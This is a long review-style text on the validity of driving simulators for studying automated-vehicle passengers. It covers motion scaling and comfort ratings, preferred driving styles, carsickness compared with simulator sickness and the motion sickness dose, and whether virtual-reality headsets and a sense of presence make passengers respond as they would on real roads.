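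### Why half the motion may feel right

The Daimler researchers favoured an explanation based on speed. People tend to underestimate speed in virtual scenes, and the sideways push on a given path grows with the square of the speed. If 50 kilometres per hour looks like 35, passengers expect only about half the push that the real car produces, so a platform that reproduces all of it feels about twice as strong as they expect. If this explanation is right, scaling the motion down roughly compensates for the underestimated speed.

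Other simulator studies fit this account. In *Motion scaling for high-performance driving simulators* (2013), 65 people drove a slalom in three advanced simulators. They preferred motion weaker than the real car's, and found anything from 0.4 to 0.75 times its real strength acceptable. *Modelling visual-vestibular integration and adaptation* (2018) describes the same preference as a consistent finding in slalom studies. Kolff and colleagues report that when BMW reproduced the full sideways motion of a slalom, participants found it too strong and preferred factors of up to 0.8. *Personal visual-vestibular coherence and simulator sickness* (2025), by Bos, Reuten and colleagues, cites evidence that motion in a straight line works best when people see about twice as much of it as they feel.

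Much of this evidence comes from drivers in a slalom and concerns realism or driving performance more than comfort. It also shows that reduced motion feels right, but not why. Kolff and colleagues call the speed explanation a possible hypothesis, and *Tuning of the lateral specific force gain based on human motion perception* describes an experiment on whether the excess strength depends instead on the frequency and size of the movements. The Daimler team did not report asking participants how fast they seemed to be going. If the speed explanation is correct, full motion should feel normal when the picture conveys speed properly, and researchers could test this.

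A study by van Leeuwen and colleagues gave less support to scaling. Sixteen passengers rode through bends at 50 kilometres per hour and turned a knob to show how badly the motion they felt matched what they saw. The researchers varied the sideways force from 40% to about 128% of its real value. The mismatch grew significantly at 60% and below, but not above 100%, where it should have grown if full motion already felt too strong.

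However, the researchers had first driven the participants through ten bends at full strength and told them to treat these as correct, which may have taught them to expect strong motion. The type of manoeuvre also matters. At the entry to a bend, only the 40% version was significantly worse than full motion, but in the long middle part and at the exit, the 50% and 60% versions were too. A lane change is short and has no long middle part. The Daimler team recommended factors of about 50 to 60%, but van Leeuwen and colleagues thought at least 70% was more appropriate for bends, so Daimler's figure may be too low for simulating a curved slip road.

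Simulated rides feel more realistic with some motion than with none. Kolff and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived realism between factors of 0.8 and 0.4, but both were clearly better than no motion. In *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* (2025), participants also rated several kinds of motion as similarly realistic and a version without motion as less so. These results suggest that a wide range of factors is acceptable for realism, but two factors that feel equally real can still differ in comfort.

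### How far to trust the match

Between the two Daimler set-ups, the researchers changed the strength of the sideways motion, turned the cabin, and raised the forward and braking motion from 17% to 60%. In the crosswise set-up, passengers felt a faint push as the car sped up to 50 kilometres per hour and then the full force of the lane change. In the lengthwise set-up, they felt both at about half strength.

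That imbalance may have caused the poor ratings. BMW has a similar simulator, in which engineers can turn the car to face along or across the direction of greatest travel. Kolff and colleagues report that people often preferred equal scaling in all directions and found unequal scaling unrealistic, even when it brought the total motion closer to that of a real car. They knew of no study that had tested this preference. Daimler's results could therefore mean that full sideways motion was too strong in itself, or that it was too strong compared with motion in other directions. A fair test would keep the cabin in one position and the forward motion at one strength, and vary only the sideways motion.

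The evidence that the lengthwise set-up matched the track is also weaker than the conclusion suggests, because it comes from non-significant differences rather than an equivalence test. With groups of 28 and 22, the 95% margin of error for a difference in average ratings is 1.96 × √(1/28 + 1/22), or about 0.56 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). Even identical averages would have been consistent with a true difference of that size.

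For lane changes, the F value of 1.93 implies that average ratings in the lengthwise simulator and on the track differed by about 0.40 standard deviations (on the squared ratings that the researchers analysed). The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly a whole standard deviation. The same calculation gives about 0.83 for the crosswise simulator. Halving the sideways motion may therefore have reduced the error by about half without removing it.

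The case for relative validity is better. In the comparison between the lengthwise simulator and the track, comfort differed greatly among the six versions of the lane change (effect size 0.47), while the interaction between version and setting was small (0.03). Passengers distinguished gentle from brisk lane changes in much the same way in both settings. A designer could reasonably use such a simulator to choose between two lane changes within the range that Daimler tested.

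The real-car ratings came from a closed track 280 metres long. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers that distance in about 20 seconds, so the experiment could not show how comfort changes over a long trip or at motorway speeds. The only other traffic was the vehicle involved in the manoeuvre. In the simulator, the next run loaded automatically, but participants on the track drove the car back to the start after each run. They were therefore passengers for only part of the session, and the driving repeatedly reminded them how the real car felt.

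More recent comparisons do not settle these doubts, because Wei studied professional drivers and Bu and colleagues used a simulator that didn't move. The ride felt more comfortable in Bu and colleagues' simulator than on the road, while lane changes felt less comfortable in Daimler's crosswise simulator than on the track. Simulators can evidently err in either direction, so researchers cannot correct comfort ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

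### Which driving styles passengers prefer

Another way to check simulator findings is to see whether passengers on real roads like the same kind of driving as passengers in simulators. The comparison is loose because the studies use different people, cars and roads, but it covers longer rides and more ordinary traffic than the Daimler experiment.

Simulator studies mostly favour cautious driving. Peng's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving*, compared two human-like styles, one defensive and one aggressive, with a more robotic style. Participants found both human-like styles more comfortable than the robotic one, and the defensive style was the most comfortable, even among people who like thrills. Its advantage was greatest on difficult roads. Several measures of sideways and turning motion were related to comfort, but only one measure of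 forward motion was.

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), passengers rode on rural roads in a high-fidelity simulator. They preferred a passive style that cut corners less, kept accelerations moderate and reacted clearly to oncoming traffic. They rated it significantly higher than a replay of their own driving. People apparently accept more from a car when they are driving it themselves, or they don't realise how they drive.

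Not every study agrees on which driving style passengers prefer. *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) cites one study in which participants preferred their own style, and another in which they wanted more aggressive lane changes than their own but more defensive driving otherwise. In a study by Hartwich and colleagues, younger drivers were more comfortable with a familiar style, while older drivers preferred one faster than their own. Part of the disagreement may come from the labels. "Defensive" can mean lower speed, longer gaps, softer braking or all of these, and one researcher's defensive style may resemble another's moderate one.

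Vasile and colleagues then tested preferences on a 71-kilometre motorway route near Stuttgart. They recruited 59 Mercedes-Benz employees but had to exclude 17 because of traffic jams and equipment failures. The remaining 42 drove normally on the way out, and on the way back they drove as they would want an automated car to. Afterwards they sat in the passenger seat while driver-assistance systems drove defensively and a safety driver behind the wheel stepped in when needed. The researchers presented the car as more automated than it was.

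Passengers rated 2,544 situations on a scale from −3 to 3, and 84% of the comfort ratings were positive. Afterwards, 26 of the 42 passengers chose the car's defensive style as one they would want in an automated car. So far, these results agree with those from the simulators.

Other results from the study match the simulator findings less well. People whose own style was close to the car's gave an average comfort rating of 2.26, compared with 1.83 among those who normally drove more aggressively, but participants in the simulator study of rural roads preferred a passive style to their own. The motorway participants showed no significant difference between how they normally drove and how they said an AV should drive, although some may have found it hard to demonstrate a style that wasn't theirs.

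Each person contributed about 60 ratings, and the statistical test treated them as if they had come from separate people, so the difference in comfort is less certain than it looks. The researchers also tried only one driving style in the automated car. Aggressive drivers were a little less comfortable with it than others, but they might have liked an aggressive automated car even less.

Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, interviewed 27 people aged over 60 after a 20-minute Wizard-of-Oz ride through Delft and along a motorway. Based on the interviews, the researchers recommended smooth, cautious driving that anticipates events and reacts early to unexpected ones. But they had told the drivers to brake gently and keep large gaps, so passengers had no rougher ride to compare with. The passengers also watched the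 road on screens because wooden shields hid the driver and covered the side windows. If screens make cars seem slower, full motion may have felt too strong here too, even though the car and the traffic were real.

Most passengers find a cautious, smooth AV acceptable, both in simulators and on the road. Results from the two settings are not yet consistent on whether people want an AV to drive more gently than they do. Settling this would require the same passengers to experience at least two driving styles in both settings.

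Passengers' comfort can also depend on why the car is braking. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Carlowitz and colleagues in which passengers preferred gentle braking at crossings but accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was giving way to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. A simulator that leaves out the pedestrian, or shows one too indistinctly, could therefore produce misleading comfort ratings even if it reproduces the braking accurately.

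### Smoothness and safety as parts of comfort

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of comfort. According to a summary Peng cites, most definitions share the view that comfort is subjective, depends on physical, bodily and psychological factors, and arises from a person's reaction to the surroundings. She defines it as a state involving "subjective feelings of ease and pleasantness" that changes with expectations, traffic and communication with the vehicle. Based on a workshop with 11 experts, she and her colleagues separated physical comfort, which includes acceleration, vibration, noise and seating, from psychological comfort, which includes trust, perceived safety and whether the car behaves as expected.

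Passengers can be psychologically comfortable but physically uncomfortable, or the reverse. Peng and colleagues found the first combination among their older passengers in Delft. If a study collects only an overall comfort rating, a nervous passenger in a smooth car and a relaxed passenger in a jerky one may give the same number.

The motorway study offers some evidence that comfort and safety ratings respond to different things. Vasile and colleagues asked passengers to rate the same situations for both. Comfort ratings were slightly higher when the car's driving style was closer to the passenger's own, with a rank correlation of 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation for safety was 0.00. But 68% of safety ratings were at the top of the scale, compared with 55% of comfort ratings, so safety ratings had less room to vary.

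Ratings of smoothness depend on how the simulator's platform moves, and Daimler's results suggest that moderate scaling of that motion can preserve how passengers rank several lane changes. How safe passengers feel, however, depends on whether they believe something could go wrong. No platform setting can create that belief, and a closed track does little to create it.

The Daimler rating probably measured mostly smoothness. In their comments, participants largely equated comfort with how smooth the manoeuvre was and how well the car anticipated what was ahead. The researchers acknowledged that feeling safe may have influenced the ratings and argued that nobody can be comfortable without feeling safe. They had earlier tried a scale with several dimensions, but participants found it difficult to use.

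Danger was low on the track and absent in the simulator, so passengers had little reason to feel safer in one than in the other. The difference in how safe they feel might be much larger in heavy traffic, where a passenger beside a real lorry has reason to feel unsafe.

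## Carsickness: why simulators make passengers less ill than roads do

Carsickness usually takes minutes to build up and comes mostly from low-frequency motion, which simulator platforms reproduce worst. When researchers replayed real drives on such platforms, passengers became much less ill than in the car. Some researchers think a correction can account for this difference, while others argue that the illness people get in a simulator is mostly not carsickness.

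### Why slow motion makes people ill

According to the leading explanation of motion sickness, sensory mismatch, people become ill when the brain's predictions of how the body will move and tilt keep disagreeing with signals from the eyes and the balance organs in the inner ear. Bos, Nooij and Souman (2021), in *(Im)possibilities of studying carsickness in a driving simulator*, argue that a conflict between eyes and inner ear makes sickness worse but is not its root cause. Even blind people can get motion sick. A passenger reading a phone sees a still screen while feeling the car turn, and also can't see the next bend coming, which makes the car's motion harder to predict.

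The balance organs respond the same way to acceleration and tilt. In everyday life, quick changes in their signals usually come from movement and lasting ones from tilt. According to one common explanation, motion that repeats every few seconds causes sickness because it falls between the two, so the brain often misinterprets it.

Experiments show that motion repeated slowly, within a certain range of frequencies, causes the most sickness. For *Advancing ISO 2631-1 by considering pre-emesis symptoms in carsickness* (2024), Bos, Souman and colleagues moved 96 volunteers forwards and backwards, sideways or up and down for 20 minutes at a time. The peak acceleration was always 2 metres per second squared, but the frequency ranged from 0.06 hertz (one cycle every 17 seconds) to 3.2 hertz (about three cycles a second). Sickness peaked at around 0.2 hertz, or one cycle every five seconds, and a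 single curve fitted the results for all three directions well enough. Papaioannou and Shyrokau treat all frequencies below about 0.5 hertz as the range most likely to cause sickness.

Irmak, de Winkel and Happee (2025) had people driven around Delft for *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, and found that ordinary driving contains plenty of low-frequency motion. Reproducing this motion in a simulator takes a lot of space. A car that pulls away and stops again in one smooth five-second cycle, with a peak acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, covers about 8 metres. A ten-second cycle at the same peak acceleration covers about 32 metres, because halving the frequency quadruples the distance. Most six-legged simulator platforms can travel no more than one or two metres.

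### Measuring the motion and the illness

Researchers use the motion sickness dose value to estimate how sickening the motion of a ride is. They filter the recorded acceleration so that the most sickening frequencies count fully and the others count less. Then they square the filtered acceleration at each moment, add up the squares over the whole ride and take the square root:

dose = √(∫ a_w(t)² dt)

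Here a_w is the frequency-weighted acceleration. If it stays at 0.5 metres per second squared for 25 minutes (1,500 seconds), the dose is √(0.5² × 1,500), or about 19.4. Halving the acceleration halves the dose to 9.7, but halving the duration only lowers it to 13.7. A simulator that reproduced a tenth of the weighted acceleration would deliver a dose of 1.9 in the same time. It would have to run for about 42 hours to reach 19.4, and the formula would be useless by then because it doesn't account for recovery.

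The usual frequency weights come from the standard ISO 2631-1, which predicts vomiting from vertical motion, such as that on ships. Car passengers feel mostly horizontal motion and are more likely to have milder symptoms than to vomit. In the 2024 experiments, Bos and colleagues found that these milder symptoms peaked at 0.23 hertz, compared with 0.17 in the standard, and that higher-frequency motion caused more of them than the standard implies. A ride with a low dose by the standard can therefore still make people feel unwell.

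The Misery Scale rates how ill a passenger feels from 0 to 10. A rating of 0 means no problems and 1 means slight unease. From 2 to 5, symptoms such as dizziness, headache and sweating grow from vague to severe. Nausea starts at 6 and worsens up to 9, and 10 means vomiting. The numbers follow the order in which symptoms usually appear, but the steps are not equal, so a passenger at 4 is not twice as ill as one at 2. Researchers average the ratings anyway, so ratios between averages are only a rough guide.

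### Carsickness and simulator sickness

A car's motion causes carsickness, while the simulator itself causes simulator sickness. Bos and colleagues (2021) use "simulator sickness" only for sickness that occurs during the simulated ride but not during the real one. In their view, carsickness cannot occur in a fixed-base simulator. People who get sick in a real car while blindfolded would most likely feel fine blindfolded in such a simulator.

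A moving-base simulator can cause both carsickness and simulator sickness, because washout and tilt add false movements to the car's motion. A participant's rating covers both. A simulator that causes too little carsickness could therefore produce the same average rating as the road by accident, if simulator sickness makes up the difference.

Such a match might not hold for people of other ages. *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research* (Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people become less prone to carsickness as they get older but more prone to simulator sickness. A simulator that correctly predicts average carsickness among students could therefore easily be wrong for pensioners.

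Papaioannou and Shyrokau also cite an experiment by Himmels and colleagues in which more advanced simulators made people less ill on the same drive, though the difference depended on the scenario. If sickness in a simulator were only a weakened form of carsickness, better motion should make people more ill.

### The same drive on a road, a track and a platform

Papaioannou and Shyrokau replayed a recorded road drive of about 25 minutes to 28 people in the Delft simulator. The participants watched tennis or ice hockey on a tablet and counted extra balls that the researchers had edited into the video, so they had little reason to look up. The researchers compared them with 47 people from an earlier study, who had ridden in a car on both the original route and a test-track version of it.

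The average peak rating was 2.74 on the road, 2.34 on the track and 1.07 in the simulator. The dose in the simulator was 9 to 10 times lower than on the road or track, mainly because the platform could not travel far enough to reproduce slow motion. The researchers also kept the platform's tilt too slight for people to notice, which limited how much of the missing push the tilt could replace.

The three groups' ratings were similar for the first 13 minutes. From minute 14 onwards, the simulator group was significantly less ill than both other groups when the researchers corrected only for the two comparisons in each minute. But two comparisons a minute for 25 minutes make 50 tests, and a few of those would look significant by chance. After a correction for all 50, almost none of the differences remained significant. The paper's text gives minutes 15 and 25 as the exceptions, but its listed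 p-values indicate minutes 15 and 16.

The settings may still have differed during the rest of the ride, because testing each minute separately ignores that the difference was always in the same direction once it appeared. When the researchers analysed the whole ride together, they found no significant difference in the overall level of sickness (p = 0.229), but sickness grew at significantly different rates in the three settings (p < 0.001). The second result may be less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis used some 3,700 ratings from only 75 people, and people differ greatly in how fast they become ill.

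Some of the gap may also come from the choice of participants. The simulator group was younger (22 on average, compared with 28) and included highly susceptible people, whom the car study had excluded. The groups had similar average scores on a questionnaire about past motion sickness (12.4 and 13.0), but individual scores varied much more in the simulator group. That group probably also included more people who hardly ever feel ill, which would have lowered its average sickness in the study.

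The rule of stopping at a rating of 6, by contrast, probably makes the simulator's shortfall look smaller than it is. When someone stopped, the researchers filled in a 6 for the remaining minutes. Eight people reached that point on the road and six on the track, and some of them would presumably have become more ill if the car had kept going, so the ratings for the real rides are probably too low.

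### How a test track compares with the road

The 47 car passengers are a useful benchmark because the same people rode both on the road and in a car park. Harmankaya, Brietzke and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Motion Sickness Assessment*, recreated the road drive in a fenced-off car park of 70 by 175 metres. Their software planned a winding path on which the car reproduced most of the road's accelerations at about a third of the speed. This was possible because a tight bend taken slowly can push passengers sideways as hard as a wide bend taken fast. The sideways accelerations matched well, but the forward and braking accelerations were weaker than on the road, and the car turned more.

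The dose was 12% lower on the track than on the road, and Harmankaya and colleagues found that the average peak rating was 15% lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. *Test-track and On-road studies*, by Pham Xuan, Brietzke and colleagues, reports almost identical average ratings over the whole ride, at 1.45 on the track and 1.43 on the road. Neither team ran an equivalence test, so a modest difference remains possible. Software drove on the track, but a human drove on the road because the rules did not allow automated driving there.

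Even so, the comparison helps to explain why simulators make people less ill: probably because some of the motion is missing, rather than because participants know they are in an experiment. An empty car park is also an artificial setting, yet people became about as ill there as on the road once the car reproduced most of the motion. This applies to passengers looking at a screen. Those who look out of the window see very different things in a car park and in traffic, which could affect how ill they become.

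Individual passengers' ratings were less consistent than the averages. Their peak sickness ratings on the track explained only about 45% of the variation in their peak ratings on the road, although both rides were in the same car and usually a few days apart. Researchers cannot expect a simulator to predict a person's carsickness much better than another car ride does.

### The dispute over simulators

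Talsma and colleagues are more optimistic about simulators. They tested the same 25 people in a car and in a moving-base simulator on different days. For the car ride, a researcher drove on a closed airfield, alternating steady driving with slaloms and stop-and-go driving. The driver used a metronome to time the slaloms and stop-and-go driving at 0.2 hertz. Participants worked on Sudoku puzzles, with a prize for the best score, and rated their sickness every 30 seconds. A ride ended early if their rating reached 7 or they asked to stop.

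The average sickness rating was 3.43 in the car and 1.33 in the simulator. Fourteen people ended the car ride early, but nobody ended the simulator ride early. People who became more ill in the car also tended to become more ill in the simulator (correlation 0.57). In both settings, sickness rose faster during the slaloms and stop-and-go driving than during the steady stretches. Talsma and colleagues concluded that the simulator had relative validity, and that researchers might use a conversion factor to apply its results to real cars. They warned that the factor would depend on the simulator and its motion cueing.

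The researchers' standard for relative validity was a strong correlation between the settings combined with a difference in level. The simulator does not meet the stricter definition, because provocative driving made people ill significantly faster in the car than in the simulator, while steady driving had about the same effect in both. The two driving styles ranked in the same order in both settings, but the difference between them was smaller in the simulator.

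In 2021, Bos and colleagues had argued that carsickness mostly cannot be studied in simulators. They gave six reasons, half of which concern motion. Fixed-base simulators have none, motion cueing adds false movements, and platforms have too little travel for slow motion. The other half concern the picture:

- Displays distort depth, partly because the whole image lies at one fixed distance from the eyes.
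- As in the comfort studies, people underestimate motion in a virtual scene.
- When a car tilts, it tilts its passengers with it, but when only the picture tilts, people tend to lean the opposite way.

Bos and colleagues concluded that a simulator can produce carsickness only if it shows no artificial view of the outside and reproduces the car's true motion. In an experiment they cite by Kuiper and colleagues, blindfolded people became significantly ill on a platform with just 2 metres of travel. With so little travel, sickness peaks at 0.35 hertz instead of around 0.2, because the platform can't accelerate strongly at lower frequencies. Bos and colleagues think such set-ups can be used to test whether warning sounds, better air or a different seating position reduce sickness.

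The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Talsma and colleagues accept that fixed-base simulators are unsuitable, and their participants were looking down at a puzzle, which removes much of the problem with the simulator's picture. The two sides still disagree about whether a platform that weakens slow motion produces mild carsickness or something else.

The symptoms in the Talsma experiment could support either view. Nausea and other stomach symptoms scored highest in the car, while dizziness and tiredness scored highest in the simulator. Talsma and colleagues think the simulator participants hadn't become ill enough to develop stomach symptoms. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* cites the same difference as a reason to doubt that laboratory results apply directly to cars. Researchers could test these views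 by comparing the symptoms of people who had reached the same overall sickness rating in each setting.

The correlation of 0.57 is weaker evidence than it seems. Irmak and colleagues showed 22 people a rotating scene in a virtual-reality headset. In a separate session, the same people rode around Delft in the back seat of a car while doing a visual task on a laptop. Those who became more ill from the headset also tended to become more ill in the car, although the scene did not imitate driving. A questionnaire about past motion sickness predicted carsickness about as well as the headset did. Some people are evidently prone to every kind of motion sickness, so sickness in a simulator would probably correlate with sickness in a car even if the simulator reproduced carsickness poorly. Talsma and colleagues' finding that sickness varied with driving style is better evidence, because a general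 proneness to sickness cannot explain it.

### Testing the conversion factor

Dividing the two averages from the Talsma experiment gives a conversion factor of about 2.6. Multiplying the peak rating of 1.07 in Papaioannou and Shyrokau's simulator by this factor gives a predicted road rating of 2.8, close to the actual 2.74. The match is encouraging, but luck probably played a part. One study averaged ratings over the whole ride, while the other averaged each person's peak. The studies also had different stopping rules, and only one simulator used tilt.

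The factor looks less reliable when compared with the change in motion. Talsma and colleagues did not report a dose, but they reported their filter settings. At 0.2 hertz, a filter with those settings would let through roughly a tenth of the car's motion, and further scaling would reduce that to about 7%.

| Comparison | How many times weaker the sickening motion was | How many times lower the ratings were |
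|---|---|---|
| Track against road (Harmankaya and colleagues) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Simulator against track (Papaioannou and Shyrokau) | 9 to 10 | 2.2 |
| Simulator against road (Papaioannou and Shyrokau) | 9 to 10 | 2.6 |
| Simulator against car on airfield (Talsma and colleagues) | About 14 at 0.2 hertz (estimate from filter settings) | 2.6 |

Motion and sickness ratings fell by similar proportions from the road to the track, but in the simulators motion fell far more than ratings did. If ratings had fallen in proportion to the motion dose, the average peak rating in Papaioannou and Shyrokau's simulator would have been about 0.3, less than a third of the actual figure.

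Simulator sickness could account for part of the excess. The standard's weights could account for more, because they give little weight to faster motion. The platform keeps this motion, and it causes more mild symptoms than the standard assumes. Watching a tablet for 25 minutes may by itself have made some participants feel tired or uneasy. Neither research team had a group that did the same task without motion, so it is unknown how much of the 1.07 this explains.

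A conversion factor based on the dose would be wrong, because multiplying the rating of 1.07 by 9 or 10 gives about 10, which would mean that the average passenger vomits. A factor based on ratings does better, but it has to change during the ride. In Papaioannou and Shyrokau's data, it would be close to 1 for the first 13 minutes and above 2 by the end. They suggest that simulator results might be valid up to a certain level of sickness, and Talsma and colleagues found similar ratings in both settings in the first five minutes. This early agreement is weak evidence of validity, though, because hardly anyone is ill yet in either setting.

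Multiplying simulator ratings by a single factor cannot correct them for individuals either. Some of Talsma and colleagues' participants became ill only in the car, so their simulator ratings of zero would stay at zero. A simulator rating of 5 would become 13 on a scale that ends at 10.

A better correction would predict how many passengers reach a given rating, based on the motion, the length of the ride and the passengers' susceptibility. Bos and colleagues were working on such a model in 2024. The model would need data from experiments that vary the strength of the motion. In *Amplitude and Temporal Dynamics of Motion Sickness*, for example, 17 people in blacked-out glasses rode a platform that moved forwards and backwards by different amounts.

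Any such model has to include susceptibility, because dose alone is a poor predictor of how ill an individual will feel. In the car rides that Pham Xuan and colleagues analysed, the people who received the highest doses never felt ill, while some others reached a rating of 6 at much lower doses. The stopping rule explains part of this pattern, since people who became ill left the car early and so received less motion.

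Until such a correction exists, an operator who wants to know how many passengers will feel ill on a 25-minute trip has to test them in a real car, though a well-planned test track may be enough in place of the road. A moving-base simulator can still help compare driving styles for passengers who aren't looking outside, but small improvements will be hard to detect. For example, a gentler braking style that cut sickness by a third would lower the average peak sickness score by 0.9 points on the road but by less than 0.4 in the simulator.

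The low rate of sickness in simulators may also affect other measurements, such as how safe passengers feel. Pham Xuan and colleagues found that passengers who became more ill also felt less safe, both on the road and on the track (rank correlations of −0.37 and −0.36). Feeling ill may make people trust a ride less, or anxious people may become ill more easily. If illness reduces the feeling of safety, a simulator that makes hardly anyone ill will make an AV seem safer to its passengers than it would on a long drive through town.

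## Virtual-reality headsets and the feeling of realism

Motion platforms are meant to make a simulated ride feel physically right, while headsets change what the rider sees. The argument for headsets is that surrounding people with the virtual street should give them a stronger sense of presence, the feeling of being in the simulated place, than screens do. People who feel present should respond more as they would in life, so their responses should carry over to real traffic.

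Zou, O'Hern and colleagues (2021) write in *On-road Virtual Reality Autonomous Vehicle (VRAV) Simulator* that greater presence "might evoke more realistic driving performance and behaviours" and so should make results more valid. This argument can fail because a headset may not make people feel more present than whatever it replaces, or because a person who feels present at a busy junction may still know that nothing there can hurt them.

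### What a headset adds to a ride

Zou and colleagues separated the effect of the headset from the effect of the car. Twenty-eight people aged 19 to 57 travelled a one-kilometre route beside a Monash University campus in Australia, once in each of four settings. In two settings, they rode in a real car with a partition hiding the driver, and either wore a headset or looked out of the windows. The other two settings used a fixed-base simulator, which showed a virtual copy of the route either in the headset or on three monitors.

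The virtual route included the roundabout, campus buildings and speed humps from the real route, so passengers in the moving car saw each hump as they felt it. Virtual cars and pedestrians moved about but never got in the way. The headset also showed participants a virtual body and copied their hand movements.

| Average score (maximum) | Real car, no headset | Real car, headset | Laboratory, headset | Laboratory, screens |
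|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological validity (5) | 4.55 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Sense of physical space (5) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Engagement (5) | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.79 | 3.17 |
| Realism (10) | Not asked | 7.29 | 7.46 | 4.96 |
| Arousal (10) | 3.60 | 4.32 | 4.71 | 3.03 |
| Simulator sickness (higher is worse) | 4.14 | 9.75 | 14.5 | 5.87 |
| Workload (100) | 12.2 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

The first three rows come from a presence questionnaire. In it, "ecological validity" means the participants' own rating of how lifelike the experience was, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in simulator research. Replacing the screens with a headset raised this score by 0.50 in the laboratory, but replacing the view of the real street through the car windows with a headset lowered it by 0.54. The sense of physical space followed the same pattern, although engagement was higher with the headset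 in both places.

The realism scores are more surprising, because the moving car's acceleration, bumps and engine noise apparently did not make the ride feel more real. Participants rated how far they agreed that the realism was almost the same as in the real world, and the researchers converted the answers to a score out of 10. The stationary headset scored 7.46 and the headset in the moving car 7.29. Of the 24 people who answered, 96% agreed with the statement for the stationary headset and 71% for the moving one.

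One likely reason is that the real car gave passengers more chances to notice a mismatch. They could hear rain, a turn indicator or an approaching vehicle that did not appear in the headset. They also sat on the left of the real car while the headset placed them in the virtual driver's seat on the right, a mismatch that was absent in the laboratory, where they sat in a driver's seat. The study collected too few answers to establish whether the headset experience felt more real in the car or in the laboratory, but it does not support the idea that adding motion makes a large difference.

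How real a simulator feels is a poor guide to how closely it reproduces the physical ride. Participants complained that they felt no bumps or acceleration in the screen simulator. The stationary headset lacked the same motion, yet nearly everyone accepted it as close to real. A researcher who relied on such ratings might decide that motion was unnecessary and use the stationary headset to study carsickness, which depends on motion.

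Other evidence suggests that motion can help. *The Way of Water* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which passengers wearing headsets in a car reported more presence and enjoyment, and less nausea, when it was driving a route with curves and full turns than when it was parked. Zou and colleagues also recorded less sickness with the headset in the moving car than in the laboratory. Headsets probably make people less ill when they feel the movements they see.

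Even in the moving car, the headset more than doubled the average sickness score. All the scores were low, but the researchers had excluded people with a history of motion sickness or simulator sickness, and the drive took only about two minutes. The headset also raised workload significantly, although passengers had no task to perform. Frustration was highest with the headset in the moving car, at 16.4 out of 100, compared with 10.0 in the same car without it. Anyone using this equipment to compare driving styles would have to separate the effects of the driving from those of the headset.

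Zou and colleagues conclude that their system is an "effective alternative to conventional simulators". People tolerated the system and found it convincing, which supports this conclusion, but the results don't show that people would judge an AV in the headset as they would judge one on the road. The ride was deliberately uneventful. Experts at a planning workshop had suggested busy junctions, cyclists and blind corners, but building these would have taken too long.

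The reference ride in a real car was staged, with a human driving. Participants rated how useful and satisfying each set-up was, but not how much they trusted the vehicle or how comfortable its driving was. The study therefore provides no comparison of trust or comfort between the headset and a real AV.

### Whether presence makes people react as in life

Some evidence does link presence to natural reactions. For *On-road virtual reality driving simulator*, Goedicke (2017) put people wearing headsets in the passenger seat of a real car, with a steering wheel in front of them. Some reacted by reflex to the virtual surroundings. Goedicke and three colleagues then published the method as *VR-OOM* (2018) and considered their pilot test on six people promising.

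People can react by reflex without believing that the danger is real, as when they flinch at films. Jansen, Britten and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, distinguish between quick reactions to what a person sees and slower judgements, such as trust and perceived safety, which also draw on expectations, goals and earlier experience. A passenger could duck when a virtual lorry swerves and still report feeling safe, because a few seconds later they remember that they are in a study.

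The arousal scores in Zou and colleagues' study are a small test of whether presence brings passengers' responses closer to those in a real car, and there is no sign that the headset improved the match. The score in the real car without a headset was 3.60. The screen score was 0.57 lower, while the headset scores were 0.72 higher in the moving car and 1.11 higher in the laboratory. Individual scores varied too much to show that the screens were better.

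The novelty of virtual reality may explain the extra arousal. Eighteen of the 28 participants had never used it or had tried it only once or twice. Excitement about the equipment would look the same on this scale as excitement about the AV.

Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) tested the link more thoroughly, although with pedestrians rather than passengers, in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*. Eighteen people crossed a real road at the University of Alcalá in Spain and a full-scale virtual copy of the crossing. In both, an AV approached at 30 kilometres per hour and braked either gently or twice as hard. In some runs, a light on its front changed from red to green to signal that it would stop.

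Participants gave the virtual crossing high ratings for presence and said they felt as if they were really at a crossing, but they behaved differently than on the real road. When the car had no light signal, they let it come closer before deciding to cross. In every condition, they spent more time watching the car as they crossed. They also felt less safe, although this difference was not statistically significant when the car braked hard.

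With the light on, virtual reality and the real road no longer differed much in how safe people felt or in the distance at which they decided to cross. But the light seemed to work better in virtual reality. When the car braked hard, the light led people to cross significantly earlier in the headset but not on the real road. A company that tested the light only in virtual reality could have overestimated its benefit.

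Conversely, without the light, people on the real road felt safer when the car braked gently than when it braked hard, but in the headset the difference was not significant. A significant effect in only one setting does not prove that the effects differ, especially with 18 people. Still, researchers usually rely on relative validity for comparisons like these, and the high presence ratings did not indicate a possible mismatch.

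People were more cautious in virtual reality, even though nothing could hit them, perhaps because they found the virtual car's speed and distance harder to judge or were unsure how to move in a headset, which half of them had never worn. Passengers don't have to decide when to step out, as pedestrians do, so for them the difference between virtual reality and real life could be smaller or go the other way. The experiment does, however, contradict the general claim that people who feel present in a virtual scene behave as they would in real life.

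In the study by Bu and colleagues, passengers rated the stationary simulator as slightly more immersive on average than the headset in the real car (4.00 against 3.74 out of 5), although the evidence slightly favoured no difference. Asked to compare the two directly, 14 found the simulator more immersive, 14 chose the car and three thought them equal. Yet participants felt safer in the simulator. One said the stakes seemed lower indoors even though the virtual people were the same.

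Participants also looked around more often and in more varied ways in the car, as people do on a real street. In the simulator, they mostly faced forwards and turned their heads to follow the staged pedestrians. The immersion ratings would not have predicted this difference or the one in felt safety.

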